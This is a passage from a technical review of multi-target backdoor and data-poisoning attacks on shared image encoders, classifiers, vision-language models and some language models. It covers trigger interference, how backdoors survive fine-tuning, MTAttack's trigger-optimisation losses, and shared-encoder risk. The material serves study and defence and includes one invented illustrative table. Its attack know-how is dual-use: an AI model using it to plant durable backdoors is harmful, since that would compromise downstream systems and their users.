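Random grids may have collapsed between 2,000 and 4,000 classes because the network ran out of storage capacity, or because each class had half as many poisoned pictures at 4,000. On the 1,000-class dataset, random grids failed in the same way with five pictures per class. Repeating the 4,000-class test with 24,000 poisoned pictures would show whether the network lacked capacity or examples.

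### Other ways to cover many classes

In *Marksman Backdoor*, Doan, Lao and Li (2022) let the attacker control the training. Like Ji, Liu and colleagues, they train a trigger generator together with the victim network, but the attacker specifies the target by its class label instead of by an example picture. The generator takes this label and a picture, and adds faint noise to the whole picture. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, while using a separate patch for each class succeeded only 0.3% of the time. With 50% poisoned, the patches succeeded 95.1% of the time but reduced accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 0.2 points for the generator.

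The patches' failure at 10% poisoning does not mean that 200 separate triggers are too many. At that rate, each class would have had about 50 poisoned pictures out of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training pictures, while Schneider and colleagues' random grids needed only eight per class for 1,000 classes. Differences in the patches or the training must explain much of the gap.

*FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets every class without changing any labels. A network adds noise to a few pictures from each class to strengthen that class's features, and the classifier learns to rely on the noise. When the attacker later adds the noise for "dog" to a picture of a car, the classifier labels it "dog". On a 100-class version of ImageNet, with 0.4% of the data poisoned, or about five pictures per class, the attack's success rate averaged more than 99% across the classes. But one version of the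 noise also fooled clean networks 27% to 30% of the time, so the backdoor is responsible for only part of the success. The same may be true of Lin and colleagues' triggers, which they optimise to fool a clean ResNet-18 before poisoning any data.

Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, give each target class several triggers, any one of which can make the classifier predict that class. The triggers are greyscale images of the target class that a network hides inside other images. In their largest tests, with ten triggers for each of five classes, success rates ranged from 95.49% to 99.89%. A classifier can thus respond to 50 triggers, but it only has to sort them into five groups. The tests that poisoned as little as 2% of the data used a single target class, so they don't show how little poisoned data is needed for five.

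### Two meanings of capacity

Capacity can mean the number of separate triggers that a network stores. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) uses "backdoor capacity" this way and reports only a slight loss of performance with up to ten backdoors in one image generator. The random-grid experiments use many more triggers, with 1,000 in a ResNet-18 and 2,000 in a ResNet-101. The grids have nothing in common, so the network must learn each one from its own examples, and a new grid has no assigned class. An attacker who wants another target has to poison more data or retrain the network.

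Capacity can also mean how well a network learns one rule that maps a whole family of triggers to classes. In the programmable trojan, VGG16 learns one such rule. Its 50.27% success over 1,000 classes means that the rule gives the intended class about half the time, not that the network stores about 500 backdoors. Adding a target requires no change to the encoder's weights, so Ji, Liu and colleagues are right that the number of targets is unlimited, in the sense that an attacker can always generate another patch. The practical limit is accuracy, which depends on how much information about the target picture survives in a small patch and how well the encoder decodes it for classes unlike those in its training data.

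The universal backdoor uses coded grids that share parts, so the network can learn a rule from them, but the attacker still supplies poisoned examples for every class. One poisoned example for a class was often enough when other classes had more. Testing a class with no poisoned examples would show whether the network can respond correctly to a code it has never seen.

An attack with "one thousand targets" may rely on 1,000 separate associations, each of which could work or fail independently, or on a single learned rule that maps triggers to targets and fails on the classes it decodes poorly. Evaluators need to know which kind they are measuring, and they can find out by testing triggers left out of the attacker's training, because only a learned rule should work on those.

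### What carries over to self-supervised encoders

The attacks on whole classifiers by Schneider, Lin, Yin, Hou, Doan and their colleagues do not transfer directly to self-supervised pretraining, because they all rely on a known task and on labels, and the attacker may have neither. Schneider and colleagues also train their networks from scratch, and leave open whether their attack works when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model such as CLIP on poisoned data.

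A ResNet-18 can tell 1,000 patches apart and still classify ordinary pictures as well as before. Self-supervised encoders often use the same convolutional layers, so difficulty in telling triggers apart is unlikely to limit an attacker to a few of them. The result doesn't show that an encoder could give each patch the features of a different real class.

The programmable trojan is closer to the case of a shared encoder, because the customer trains new layers for a task that the attacker didn't know. But Ji, Liu and colleagues started from encoders trained with ImageNet's labels and used those labels again to plant the attack. They tested unknown tasks with only one encoder and five kinds of flower, and disruption could partly explain the success rate. The results make programmable attacks on self-supervised encoders plausible but give little indication of how reliable they would be.

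The attacker's access probably matters more here than for a fixed target. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) applies two data-poisoning attacks to two CLIP encoders and measures how far the features of triggered pictures move towards those of one chosen picture. The features moved very little, and the paper concludes that only attacks that train the encoder directly suit its purpose, which is to reproduce a picture's details. That is harder than producing the right class, but an encoder that responds to any target picture also needs precise control over its features, so an attacker who can only post pictures online would probably struggle to create one. A provider has the necessary access. *DSBA* assumes such an attacker, who trains a trigger generator for a self-supervised encoder. To show that such a generator is programmable, an experiment would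 have to include target classes absent from the generator's training.

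## Experiments on interference between triggers

A trigger's success rate measures its effect only on the task it was meant for. The white square could produce "stop sign" on 98% of traffic-sign pictures and also produce the green square's digit on most house numbers, and neither trigger's success rate would show the second effect. Most direct studies of how triggers affect one another use other kinds of models, so their results apply only partly to encoders.

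### Ten triggers in one classifier

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put ten triggers from earlier attacks into image classifiers trained with labels. The triggers include a single altered pixel, a checkerboard patch, a photo filter and a pattern that changes from picture to picture. In the parallel design, each trigger has its own share of the training pictures and the network learns all ten at once. In the sequential design, the network learns one trigger after another, with ten passes through the data for each. In the hybrid design, the attacker blends several triggers into the same picture.

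They also tried three ways of labelling the poisoned pictures. In the first, all ten triggers share one target class. In the second, each trigger shifts every picture to the next class in the list, so the result depends on what the picture shows. In the third, the targets are random. Each trigger apparently keeps one randomly drawn class, since success rates near 100% would otherwise be hard to explain. The table gives the parallel results on CIFAR10, averaged over four networks, with each trigger in 1% of the training pictures.

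| Labelling | All ten triggers | Checkerboard | Altered checkerboard | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared target | 98.50% | 100.00% | 99.75% | 98.1% |
| Next class in the list | 88.04% | 93.75% | 92.75% | 86.6% |
| Random targets | 86.40% | 51.61% | 41.76% | 96.3% |

Only the random targets test whether the network can tell the triggers apart. With the other two labellings, all ten triggers have the same target on any given picture, so confusing them would not cause errors. Random targets cause little trouble for eight of the triggers, but the two checkerboards, one of which is a slightly altered version of the other, fail about half the time.

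The two checkerboards' success rates add up to between 91% and 96% in each of the four networks. If a network could not tell them apart at all and their targets differed, the sum could not exceed 100%. The networks clearly detect both patterns, because both work almost perfectly when they share a target. So the networks most likely confuse the patterns and divide the triggered pictures between the two targets. Li and colleagues say only that other triggers may easily influence such fixed patterns, and they don't report which classes the networks predicted when the attack failed. The rates are consistent with test sets of only about 90 pictures per trigger (43.01%, for example, is 40 of 93), but chance could not produce a drop of 50 points.

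An encoder could fail in the same way no matter how far apart the two reference images are in its feature space. Jia and colleagues' squares differ in both colour and position, which probably helped keep them separate.

Li and colleagues also compare the ten triggers with single-trigger attacks on a ResNet-18. Success averaged 97.96% for triggers planted alone and 97.95% for triggers planted together. Because the triggers in this comparison share a target, it shows that one network can learn to respond to ten patterns but does not test whether the network confuses targets.

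The sequential results are much worse for the attacker. The single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after the network learned the checkerboard, and to 2.48% after it learned a third trigger, an optimised patch called Trojan. Li and colleagues call this overwriting, but further training alone might have erased the single-pixel backdoor. To show that the new triggers caused the drop, they would need a control trained for the same number of extra passes without a new trigger.

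They also found triggers that set off one another's backdoors. The Trojan patch activated the backdoor of Dynamic, the picture-dependent trigger, 93.66% of the time, and Dynamic activated Trojan's 79.18% of the time. They suggest that the two patterns have similar pixels because an optimisation procedure produced both. However, they don't state which labelling they used in this test. If the triggers shared a target, the result shows that the network responds similarly to both patterns, but not that either would produce a wrong target.

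The order of training could matter when a second attacker alters and republishes an encoder that already contains a backdoor, because the second alteration might erase the first. A single attacker can avoid this by training all the pairs together, as Jia and colleagues do with their loss.

### When one trigger changes another's success

A better test of interference gives each trigger a different target and keeps the number of poisoned images per trigger the same, whether the trigger is used alone or with others. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) ran this test with up to seven triggers in a ResNet-50 classifier. No training image contained more than one trigger.

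| Trigger | CIFAR10, alone | CIFAR10, together | Traffic signs, alone | Traffic signs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 92.93% | 91.58% | 90.37% | 93.22% |
| Single corner pixel | 67.12% | 34.97% | 1.00% | 93.11% |
| Blended noise | 99.99% | 99.27% | 98.50% | 99.74% |
| Blended dimples | 99.88% | 96.74% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Faint stripes | 18.90% | 45.36% | 56.95% | 49.36% |
| Optimised pattern | 75.60% | 99.93% | not tested | not tested |
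| Frequency pattern | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.67% | 100.00% |

Triggers that succeeded more than 90% of the time alone had success rates within about three points of that alongside the others. The success rates of weaker triggers changed far more, in both directions. On traffic signs, the single pixel had no effect alone but succeeded 93.11% of the time alongside the others. Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch, which sits in the same corner, caused the network to learn to attend to that corner. That does not explain the result on CIFAR10, where the pixel's success rate roughly halved when the same patch was present. The network may have mistaken the pixel for the patch, but the paper doesn't report which classes the network predicted.

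The table gives only one result per setting, so random variation between runs may also explain part of it. The network trained with only the optimised pattern had a clean-picture accuracy of 87.57%, while the other six single-trigger networks were all between 92.11% and 92.89%. That run seems to have gone unusually badly, so the apparent gain from adding other triggers could be due to chance. The results for weak triggers are a reason for similar caution about the five-point drop on traffic signs in Jia and colleagues' three-task test, because that trigger started with the least margin.

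*Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) reports more consistent interference. Each attacker's success rate fell as more attackers poisoned the same dataset. These attackers do not cooperate, so their triggers may interfere in ways that a single attacker could avoid by choosing the triggers together. The result is a reason not to assume that backdoors will coexist, but it is less relevant to an encoder whose provider plants every backdoor.

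Triggers can also share internal mechanisms without producing one another's targets. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) finds that three trigger phrases can coexist in a language model and suggests that they occupy separate regions of its internal feature space. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that such separation can be incomplete. They put eight backdoors into language models and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Removing a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged.

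The same amount of training on ordinary text had no such effect, so Bouger and colleagues can rule out simple forgetting. Two triggers in an image encoder could likewise produce the right targets every time and still depend on some of the same weights, so high success rates and low confusion would not prove that the backdoors are independent.

### Wrong targets in vision-language models

Many vision-language models, which write text about a picture, contain a public image encoder such as CLIP's. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) attacked three of these models by adding poisoned pictures and captions to the fine-tuning data. Each trigger is a pattern over the whole picture, and each target is a concept the attacker wants the model to mention, such as a particular public figure. They measured cross-activation directly with a *target confusion rate*, the share of triggered pictures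 for which the model produces another trigger's target.

The table shows their results for one model, LLaVA-1.5, on a set of captioned photographs. The first five attacks are older methods that they adapted to several targets.

| Attack | Success, one target | Success, four targets | Wrong target | No target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended (cartoon overlay) | 99.80% | 92.35% | 7.43% | 0.22% |
| SIG (sine-wave stripes) | 93.00% | 27.93% | 69.43% | 2.64% |
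| ReFool (reflections) | 97.90% | 48.23% | 50.25% | 1.52% |
| WaNet (warping) | 3.30% | 9.98% | 31.20% | 58.82% |
| VL-Trojan (optimised noise) | 99.90% | 92.18% | 7.73% | 0.09% |
| MTAttack | 99.90% | 98.13% | 1.85% | 0.02% |

With the stripes, the model produced one of the four targets on 97% of triggered pictures, but the right one on only 28%, barely more than the 25% expected from choosing among the four at random. It had learned to detect triggers but not to tell them apart. With two targets, it produced the right one 51.10% of the time and the wrong one 45.40%. The single-target success rate, 93.00%, does not reveal this problem.

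Much of the confusion comes from how Wang, Pang and colleagues adapted the older attacks. Their striped triggers are one sine wave shifted by different offsets, so they look very similar. The cartoon overlays are variants of the same character, and VL-Trojan's patterns come from separate optimisation runs with different random starts. An attacker could choose stripes with different directions or widths and might get far less confusion. The results therefore compare particular sets of triggers and don't establish that stripes or reflections can serve only one target. Confusion also doesn't always rise with the number of targets. Going from four targets to eight, it fell from 7.43% to 7.10% for the cartoon overlays and rose from 1.85% to 3.16% for MTAttack.

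MTAttack reduces confusion by optimising all the triggers together before any poisoning takes place. The image encoder $g$ stays fixed. Let $\hat v_i$ be a picture with trigger $i$, and let $p_1,\dots,p_N$ be adjustable vectors that serve as centres for the $N$ triggers' clusters. Another vector, $p_0$, stands for clean pictures. The first constraint, which the paper calls proxy space partitioning, is the loss

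$$L_{\text{PSP}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\sum_{k=0}^{N}e^{s(i,k)}-s(i,i)\right)\right]$$

where $s(i,k)$ is the cosine similarity between $g(\hat v_i)$ and $p_k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. This is SimCLR's contrastive loss with the logarithm expanded and no scaling constant. It falls as each triggered picture moves towards its own centre and away from the others. The other constraint, trigger prototype anchoring, makes each cluster compact:

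$$L_{\text{TPA}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert g(\hat v_i)-p_i\rVert^2\right]$$

The attacker minimises $L_{\text{PSP}}+0.001\,L_{\text{TPA}}$ by adjusting the triggers and the centres. This produces clusters that are far apart and tight, as the earlier angle example requires.

In the ablation, Wang, Pang and colleagues planted four targets in LLaVA-1.5 and tested them on another captioning dataset, COCO:

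| Constraints | Attack success | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning only | 98.78% | 1.23% |
| Anchoring only | 98.48% | 1.50% |
| Both | 99.43% | 0.58% |

*Multi-Target Backdoors in Shared Pretrained Image Encoders* concludes that anchoring alone prevents less interference than the other constraint alone. However, the difference is small: with 1,000 test pictures for each trigger, about 60 of 4,000 pictures go to the wrong target instead of 49. Using both constraints leaves about 23. It is also surprising that anchoring works so well alone, because its loss does not prevent all the centres from meeting at one point. Perhaps they started far enough apart. Testing a version with neither constraint, using random patterns of the same strength, would show how much each contributes.

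Someone attacking a shared encoder could use only part of this method. MTAttack's clusters don't have to lie near any real class, because the poisoned captions later teach the model what each cluster means. Jia and colleagues' attacker can't influence downstream training, so without a reference image, each cluster would get whatever label the customer's classifier assigned, as in NeuBA. But that attacker could still search for patterns that the clean encoder already separates well, and train the encoder to move each one to its reference image.

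### Why one model holds ten backdoors and another fails at five

*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* plants backdoors in a text-to-image model. A trigger word makes the text encoder produce a marked feature vector, which the altered image generator turns into a preset picture or a picture in Van Gogh's style. As the number of backdoors rose to ten, attack performance and ordinary picture quality declined only slightly.

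The result with ten backdoors is weaker evidence for multiple targets than it seems, because the paper reports averages over the backdoors and describes only two kinds of target. If all the style triggers have Van Gogh as their target, the model could confuse them with one another without affecting the score. Even when the attack alternates between the two kinds, there may be only two different outcomes. The paper would need a table of each trigger against each outcome to rule out confusion between triggers.

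*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund et al., 2026) reports a much lower limit for an attack that has no trigger in the picture. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, which produces tiny rounding differences. The attacker alters a classifier so that one chosen picture gets its usual label on one processor and a different label on another. With a single picture, this works more than 94% of the time on almost every combination of network and processors. The success rate stays above 50% with up to four pictures at once, but the attack becomes ineffective with five. Each setting has 100 runs, so a few unlucky attempts don't explain the decline.

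The outcomes differ mainly because the backdoors require different degrees of precision. To use rounding differences, the attacker must move the boundary between two classes until it almost touches the chosen picture. Even a very small later change to the weights can move the boundary away again. The chosen pictures are also unrelated, so each needs its own local adjustment, and the classifier must still keep at least 95% of its original performance. Möller and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicts between these adjustments. They appear to have used the same number of optimisation rounds for every set size, so a longer search might reach more than four pictures.

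A backdoor with an ordinary trigger can tolerate much more interference. A written trigger is either in the prompt or not, and the network can learn a large change in its features whenever the trigger is present. If adding another backdoor shifts that response slightly, the output stays the same.

Backdoors in image encoders are much closer to the text-to-image case. When the reference images are far apart, a cluster of triggered images can shift by many degrees without crossing a class boundary. The limit of four in the hardware attack therefore gives no reason to expect a similar limit for encoders. However, image triggers are less distinct than words, because resizing, cropping or partly covering them can weaken the pattern. Similar target classes also leave less room for error. An attacker who combined faint triggers with closely related classes might see interference with far fewer than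 ten targets.

### The table that shared encoders need

Work on self-supervised encoders has produced multi-target attacks without this kind of measurement. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023), for example, tests encoders with triggers for "rottweiler", "tabby cat" and "ambulance", but evaluates how well defences find the triggers. To measure cross-activation, an evaluator needs to test every trigger in every downstream task. Let trigger $i$ be $e_i$, and let $f_k$ be the classifier for the task that contains target $y_k$. Then

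$$C_{ik}=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\left[f_k(x\oplus e_i)=y_k\right]$$

is the share of pictures with trigger $i$ that end in target $k$. The sum runs over the $N_k$ test pictures from that task that don't really show $y_k$. When $i=k$, the value is an ordinary success rate. When $i\neq k$, it measures cross-activation.

The following numbers are invented. They describe the city's encoder with three backdoors, one for each of its classifiers.

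| Trigger and intended target | "Stop sign" in traffic signs | Digit one in house numbers | "Horse" in park animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square, for "stop sign" | 98% | 81% | 4% |
| Green square, for digit one | 2% | 99% | 5% |
| Purple square, for "horse" | 1% | 17% | 97% |
| Clean encoder, any of the squares | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The white square also produces the green square's intended effect, causing 81% of house numbers to be classified as the digit one. The purple square does so for 17%, which is close to the clean encoder's 15%. A conventional report would give only the triggers' success rates on their own targets (98%, 99% and 97%), which would make the attack look like three separate backdoors.

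The 81% still has two possible explanations. The house-number classifier may happen to read a stop sign's features as a one, or training the green backdoor into the same encoder may have changed how the encoder responds to the white square. Testing an encoder with only the white-square backdoor would distinguish them. If the white square still produced the digit one about 80% of the time, the green backdoor could not be the cause. If the rate fell to about 15%, combining the backdoors would be responsible. An evaluator who knows the reference image can also check the first explanation quickly by giving the stop-sign photograph to the house-number classifier.

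The evaluator should also record the other predicted classes. If the white square turned most house numbers into sevens, the columns above would not show it, although the house-number classifier would be just as badly compromised.

Single-target controls also show whether each intended backdoor weakens when it shares the encoder. Each control needs the same trigger, reference images and training settings as the joint attack, and both the controls and the joint attack need repeated runs with different random seeds. If success varied between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, about six runs of each version would usually be enough to detect a five-point drop, but detecting a one-point drop would take about 140. For three targets, six runs would mean 24 altered encoders, six with all three backdoors and 18 with one each. That is manageable for a ResNet-18 but would take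 a lot of compute for the largest current encoders.

The choice of classes and triggers determines how demanding the test is. An evaluator could target dissimilar classes, such as "horse" and "truck", in one encoder and similar ones, such as "cat" and "dog", in another, and plant each pair once with clearly different squares and once with similar ones. If confusion rose only with similar squares, the encoder would probably be failing to distinguish the triggers. If it rose only with similar classes, the targets' features would be too close together. Testing only similar classes with similar squares would leave the cause unclear.

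Evaluators should test pictures with two triggers separately. The closest experiment is Li and colleagues' hybrid attack, which blends four triggers into each poisoned picture and succeeds at least 90% of the time. But all four triggers have the same target, so the experiment can't show which target the classifier would predict if two triggers had different ones. For an encoder with two targets in the traffic-sign task, an evaluator could put the white and green squares on the same picture and count how often the classifier predicts each target or some third sign. A third sign is possible because the picture's features may be between those of the two references, closer to another class. The evaluator should compare the results with those for pictures that have one trigger and one harmless square of the same size, since a second square also hides part of the sign.

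## Tests of what passes to the systems built on a shared encoder

A customer who keeps an altered encoder frozen may inherit its backdoor intact, while one who retrains every layer may erase it almost at once. The number of working backdoors in the systems built on an encoder can therefore differ greatly from the number of targets planted in it.

### One attack, with the encoder frozen or fine-tuned

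The cleanest test changes only how the customer adapts the encoder. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) used BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, on a ResNet-18 encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, then built STL10 classifiers on it. With the encoder frozen, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. When they trained the whole model, success fell to 12.7% after one pass through the data, which took about 14 seconds of processor time. Jia and colleagues measured a 10.38% success rate for a clean encoder on STL10, so almost nothing of the backdoor remained.

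Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of TransTroj, whose optimised triggers imitate the target class, with BadEncoder and with NeuBA, which ties triggers to preset vectors. They fine-tuned all layers for 20 passes on each of six tasks. The table shows attack success on ResNet-18.

| Task | Training pictures | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 81.28% | 4.47% | 99.73% |
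| Caltech 101 | about 6,900 | 1.04% | 9.85% | 98.68% |
| Caltech 256 | about 23,800 | 26.87% | 2.92% | 98.79% |
| Traffic signs | 39,200 | 5.75% | 7.71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9.81% | 13.74% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.12% | 4.62% | 100% |

BadEncoder failed completely on CIFAR-10, where its 9.81% success rate was close to the baseline of about 10% for ten equally common classes. On the pet breeds, the same attack worked four times in five. These two results probably come from two altered encoders, because the pet target was apparently a Samoyed, which is not a CIFAR-10 class. They show that one attack method can work against one user of a network and fail against another, but they don't show how the same altered encoder would affect both users.

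The amount of fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. Over 20 passes, the pet classifier trained on about 74,000 pictures, counting repeats, and the CIFAR-10 classifier on a million. On VGG-11, BadEncoder's success was 75.14% on the pets, 58.99% on Caltech 101, 33.59% on Caltech 256 and below 10% on the three largest datasets, which fits this explanation well. The ResNet-18 results fit it less well, since the backdoor disappeared on Caltech 101 despite its small training set.

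A classifier can still respond to the trigger when the attack's success rate is low. On a vision transformer, BadEncoder's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.09%, far below the 10% baseline. The trigger was probably still changing the predictions, but towards a class the attacker had not chosen, as with the worst of Jia and colleagues' truck photographs.

NeuBA's results also depend strongly on the network. Its success rate ranged from 48.69% to 63.88% on VGG-11 and from 56.30% to 81.95% on the vision transformer. However, its clean ResNet-18 classifier reached only 60.43% accuracy on the pets dataset, compared with 88.09% in the tests of the other two attacks, so something else in the setup must have differed. Wang and colleagues also had to extend NeuBA from two-class tasks to tasks with more classes.

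The TransTroj paper's own attack won the comparison, which is a reason for caution about the results. The paper doesn't report how well BadEncoder worked on these encoders before fine-tuning, so some of BadEncoder's low scores may reflect a backdoor that never worked, for example because of a bad reference image. Sha and colleagues independently confirmed that full fine-tuning can erase BadEncoder, but they did not test TransTroj.

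### Why some backdoors are forgotten

If the customer's pictures don't contain the trigger, fine-tuning can erase its effect, because the training loss doesn't penalise changes in how the encoder responds to it. Each update that improves traffic-sign recognition may also change the features of pictures with the white square, and later updates need not reverse that change. The features of real stop signs shift too, and those of triggered pictures may not shift with them unless the trigger already imitates the target class, as TransTroj's does.

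The learning rate affects how quickly this happens. Sha and colleagues varied it for ordinary classifiers without a separately pretrained encoder. At 0.0001, the backdoors were still effective after 100 passes. At 0.001 they faded gradually, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one pass, though accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell. Training length also matters. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs on Caltech 256, NeuBA's success fell from 97.33% after the second pass to 46.32% after the twelfth, so a customer who stopped early would have kept a much stronger backdoor.

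Attackers can also prepare for fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues optimise their trigger against simulated fine-tuned models and train the encoder on the customer's kind of task and the backdoor together. They tested ResNet-50 on RESISC, a collection of aerial and satellite photographs with 45 classes. After full fine-tuning, their attack succeeded 87.05% of the time, compared with 22.40% for the best of four older attacks. NeuBA's success rate was 7.46%, but this counts every misclassified picture as a success. Ordinary mistakes could account for nearly all of that, since a fine-tuned classifier in the same tests was about 93% accurate.

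This durability depends on what the customer trains on. When Jin and colleagues prepared an encoder for house numbers and the customer fine-tuned it on house numbers, the flip rate was 45.22%. When the customer used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it was 0.04%, although both tasks have the same ten classes and the MNIST classifier was 99.39% accurate. The attack can therefore fail even when the customer's task includes the target class. In another test, the attacker prepared the encoder with RESISC and the customer trained on UC Merced, a different set of aerial photographs. The flip rate was 87.46%, so a change of dataset doesn't always protect the customer.

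Some customers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. In Jin and colleagues' only LoRA run, training 2.54% of the parameters for the house-number task left an attack success rate of 54.98%. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning makes language models forget backdoors more than LoRA does. If image encoders behave the same way, customers who choose LoRA to save computation will keep more of any backdoor. Jin and colleagues' one run is too little to establish this, and each of their encoders carried only one target.

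### Detection and segmentation

An encoder can also serve an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, or a segmentation model, which labels individual pixels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, found that ordinary backdoors transfer poorly to such systems. A standard patch attack succeeded 99.99% of the time in an ImageNet classifier, but only 0.03% of the time in a detector built on the same network. They attribute this to the classifier learning to associate the target class with the patch and its background together, whereas a detector has to recognise the patch as an object in its own right.

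The Pre-trained Trojan attack gives the trigger the texture of the target class and trains the network on pictures of the trigger alone on a white background. In detection, the attack succeeds if the detector draws a false box around the trigger with the target's label, such as "banana". On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, success rates for four targets ranged from 86.64% to 99.00% in detection and from 88.90% to 99.60% in segmentation.

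Liu and colleagues kept the pretrained network frozen in those tests. When they fine-tuned its later stages for detection on ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell from 88.20% to below 20% within six passes. They conclude that full fine-tuning can remove the backdoor. That is plausible, but in the runs they describe, they always kept the first two of the network's five stages frozen, and the backdoor was not fully removed.

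Most of these networks learned from labels. When Liu and colleagues attacked an encoder that Google had trained with SimCLR, their success rate was 98.38% in classification but 37.60% in detection. For BadEncoder, the rates were 73.71% and 0.40%. A company using either encoder for classification would be in far more danger than one using it for detection. The paper lists separate accuracy figures for the four COCO targets, so each target probably had its own altered network. The experiments therefore don't show whether a detector can inherit several targets from one encoder.

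### Vision-language models

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* tests an attack called BadVision on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two models that answer questions about pictures. Both use a public image encoder and keep it frozen. The trigger is faint noise across the whole picture, and the attacker trains the encoder to produce the features of one chosen image, such as a cat on a rug, for any picture with this noise. The attack succeeds if the model's caption describes the chosen image. Across five image collections, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on LLaVA and 98% to 99% on MiniGPT-4.

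The same altered encoder gave the attacker a 100% success rate in both the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, without any adjustment for the larger model. This is direct evidence that one altered file can compromise more than one system, though the two models share the same design. After three passes of fine-tuning the encoder on 30,000 clean photographs, the attack still succeeded 94.17% of the time on average.

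BadEncoder gave much less consistent results. It succeeded at least 99% of the time on MiniGPT-4's encoder, but only about 2% of the time on the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. It also lowered the quality score of LLaVA's captions for ordinary COCO pictures from 91.2 to 3.5, a drop users would quickly have noticed. The attack had worked well on CLIP in classification, but LLaVA uses far more detailed features than a classifier, which may make it harder to add the backdoor without damaging normal performance.

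BadVision is a single-target attack that plants one trigger and one target image per encoder. Its effects can still be broad, because the model can answer any question about the false image. In one example, the real picture showed vehicles stopped at a red light and the target image showed an open road. Asked whether it was safe to keep driving at the same speed, the model answered yes. An attacker who doesn't care which mistake occurs can use an untargeted version, which pushes the features of triggered pictures away from normal. This version reduced LLaVA's caption score on COCO from 95.6 to 2.4. Both versions depend on the trigger noise reaching the model, and according to the paper, changes made to pictures as they spread online may destroy that noise.

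### The arithmetic of sharing

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) calls a widely adapted model a single point of failure for the applications built on it. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) calls foundation models a single point of failure for the whole AI ecosystem. To see how sharing an encoder changes the risk, suppose each encoder has a 1% chance of being compromised, and a compromised encoder always compromises the systems built on it. Five systems can use five separate encoders, whose risks are independent, or share one.

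| | Five separate encoders | One shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised systems | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one is compromised | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance that all five are compromised | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

Sharing an encoder leaves the expected damage unchanged and makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but any failure affects every system. This matters most when the systems are supposed to back each other up, or when a city could cope with one failed service but not five.

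The figure of one in ten billion assumes that the five encoders are compromised independently. But they may come from the same provider or learn from the same web pictures, and using separate encoders helps much less in that case. If there were even a 0.1% chance of an event that compromised all five, total failure would be at least ten million times as likely as the table shows.

The shared column also assumes that every system inherits a working backdoor. If system $k$ does so with probability $q_k$ once the encoder is compromised, and these outcomes are independent, the chance that all five fail is

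$$0.01 \times q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5$$

With a single-target encoder, some of these probabilities are often zero. If the target is "stop sign" and only one of the five systems has that class, the attacker can produce the chosen error in at most one system, and the expected number of compromised systems falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The trigger may still cause errors in the other four, but the attacker can't choose which errors. A common class such as "dog" could work as a target in several classifiers, and a vision-language model has no fixed list of classes to limit the attacker.

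A multi-target encoder largely removes this limit, because the attacker can plant a suitable target for each system. Suppose an attacker sent one triggered picture to each of five classifiers, with the success rates of Wang and colleagues' five-target encoder. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would fool all five about 97% of the time, and the chance of total failure would be almost the full 1%.

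Multi-target attacks aren't always reliable. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, poisoned 0.1% of a CLIP model's training pairs with three kinds of trigger. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the attack succeeded 74.7% of the time when the triggers had different targets and 79.5% when they shared one. With a vision transformer, it succeeded 36.2% of the time with different targets and 28.5% with a shared one. Using several targets therefore didn't consistently weaken the attack. All the tests used zero-shot classification on ImageNet, though, so they don't show whether the triggers would work across several customers' tasks.

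Customers can further reduce the shared risk by fine-tuning a compromised encoder enough to erase the backdoor. If three of the five systems do this and the other two keep the encoder frozen, only those two remain in danger. An attacker also has to find out who uses the encoder, but keeping this secret offers limited protection. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone who can only query a service can work out which of several candidate encoders it uses.

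### Backdoors in encoders already in use

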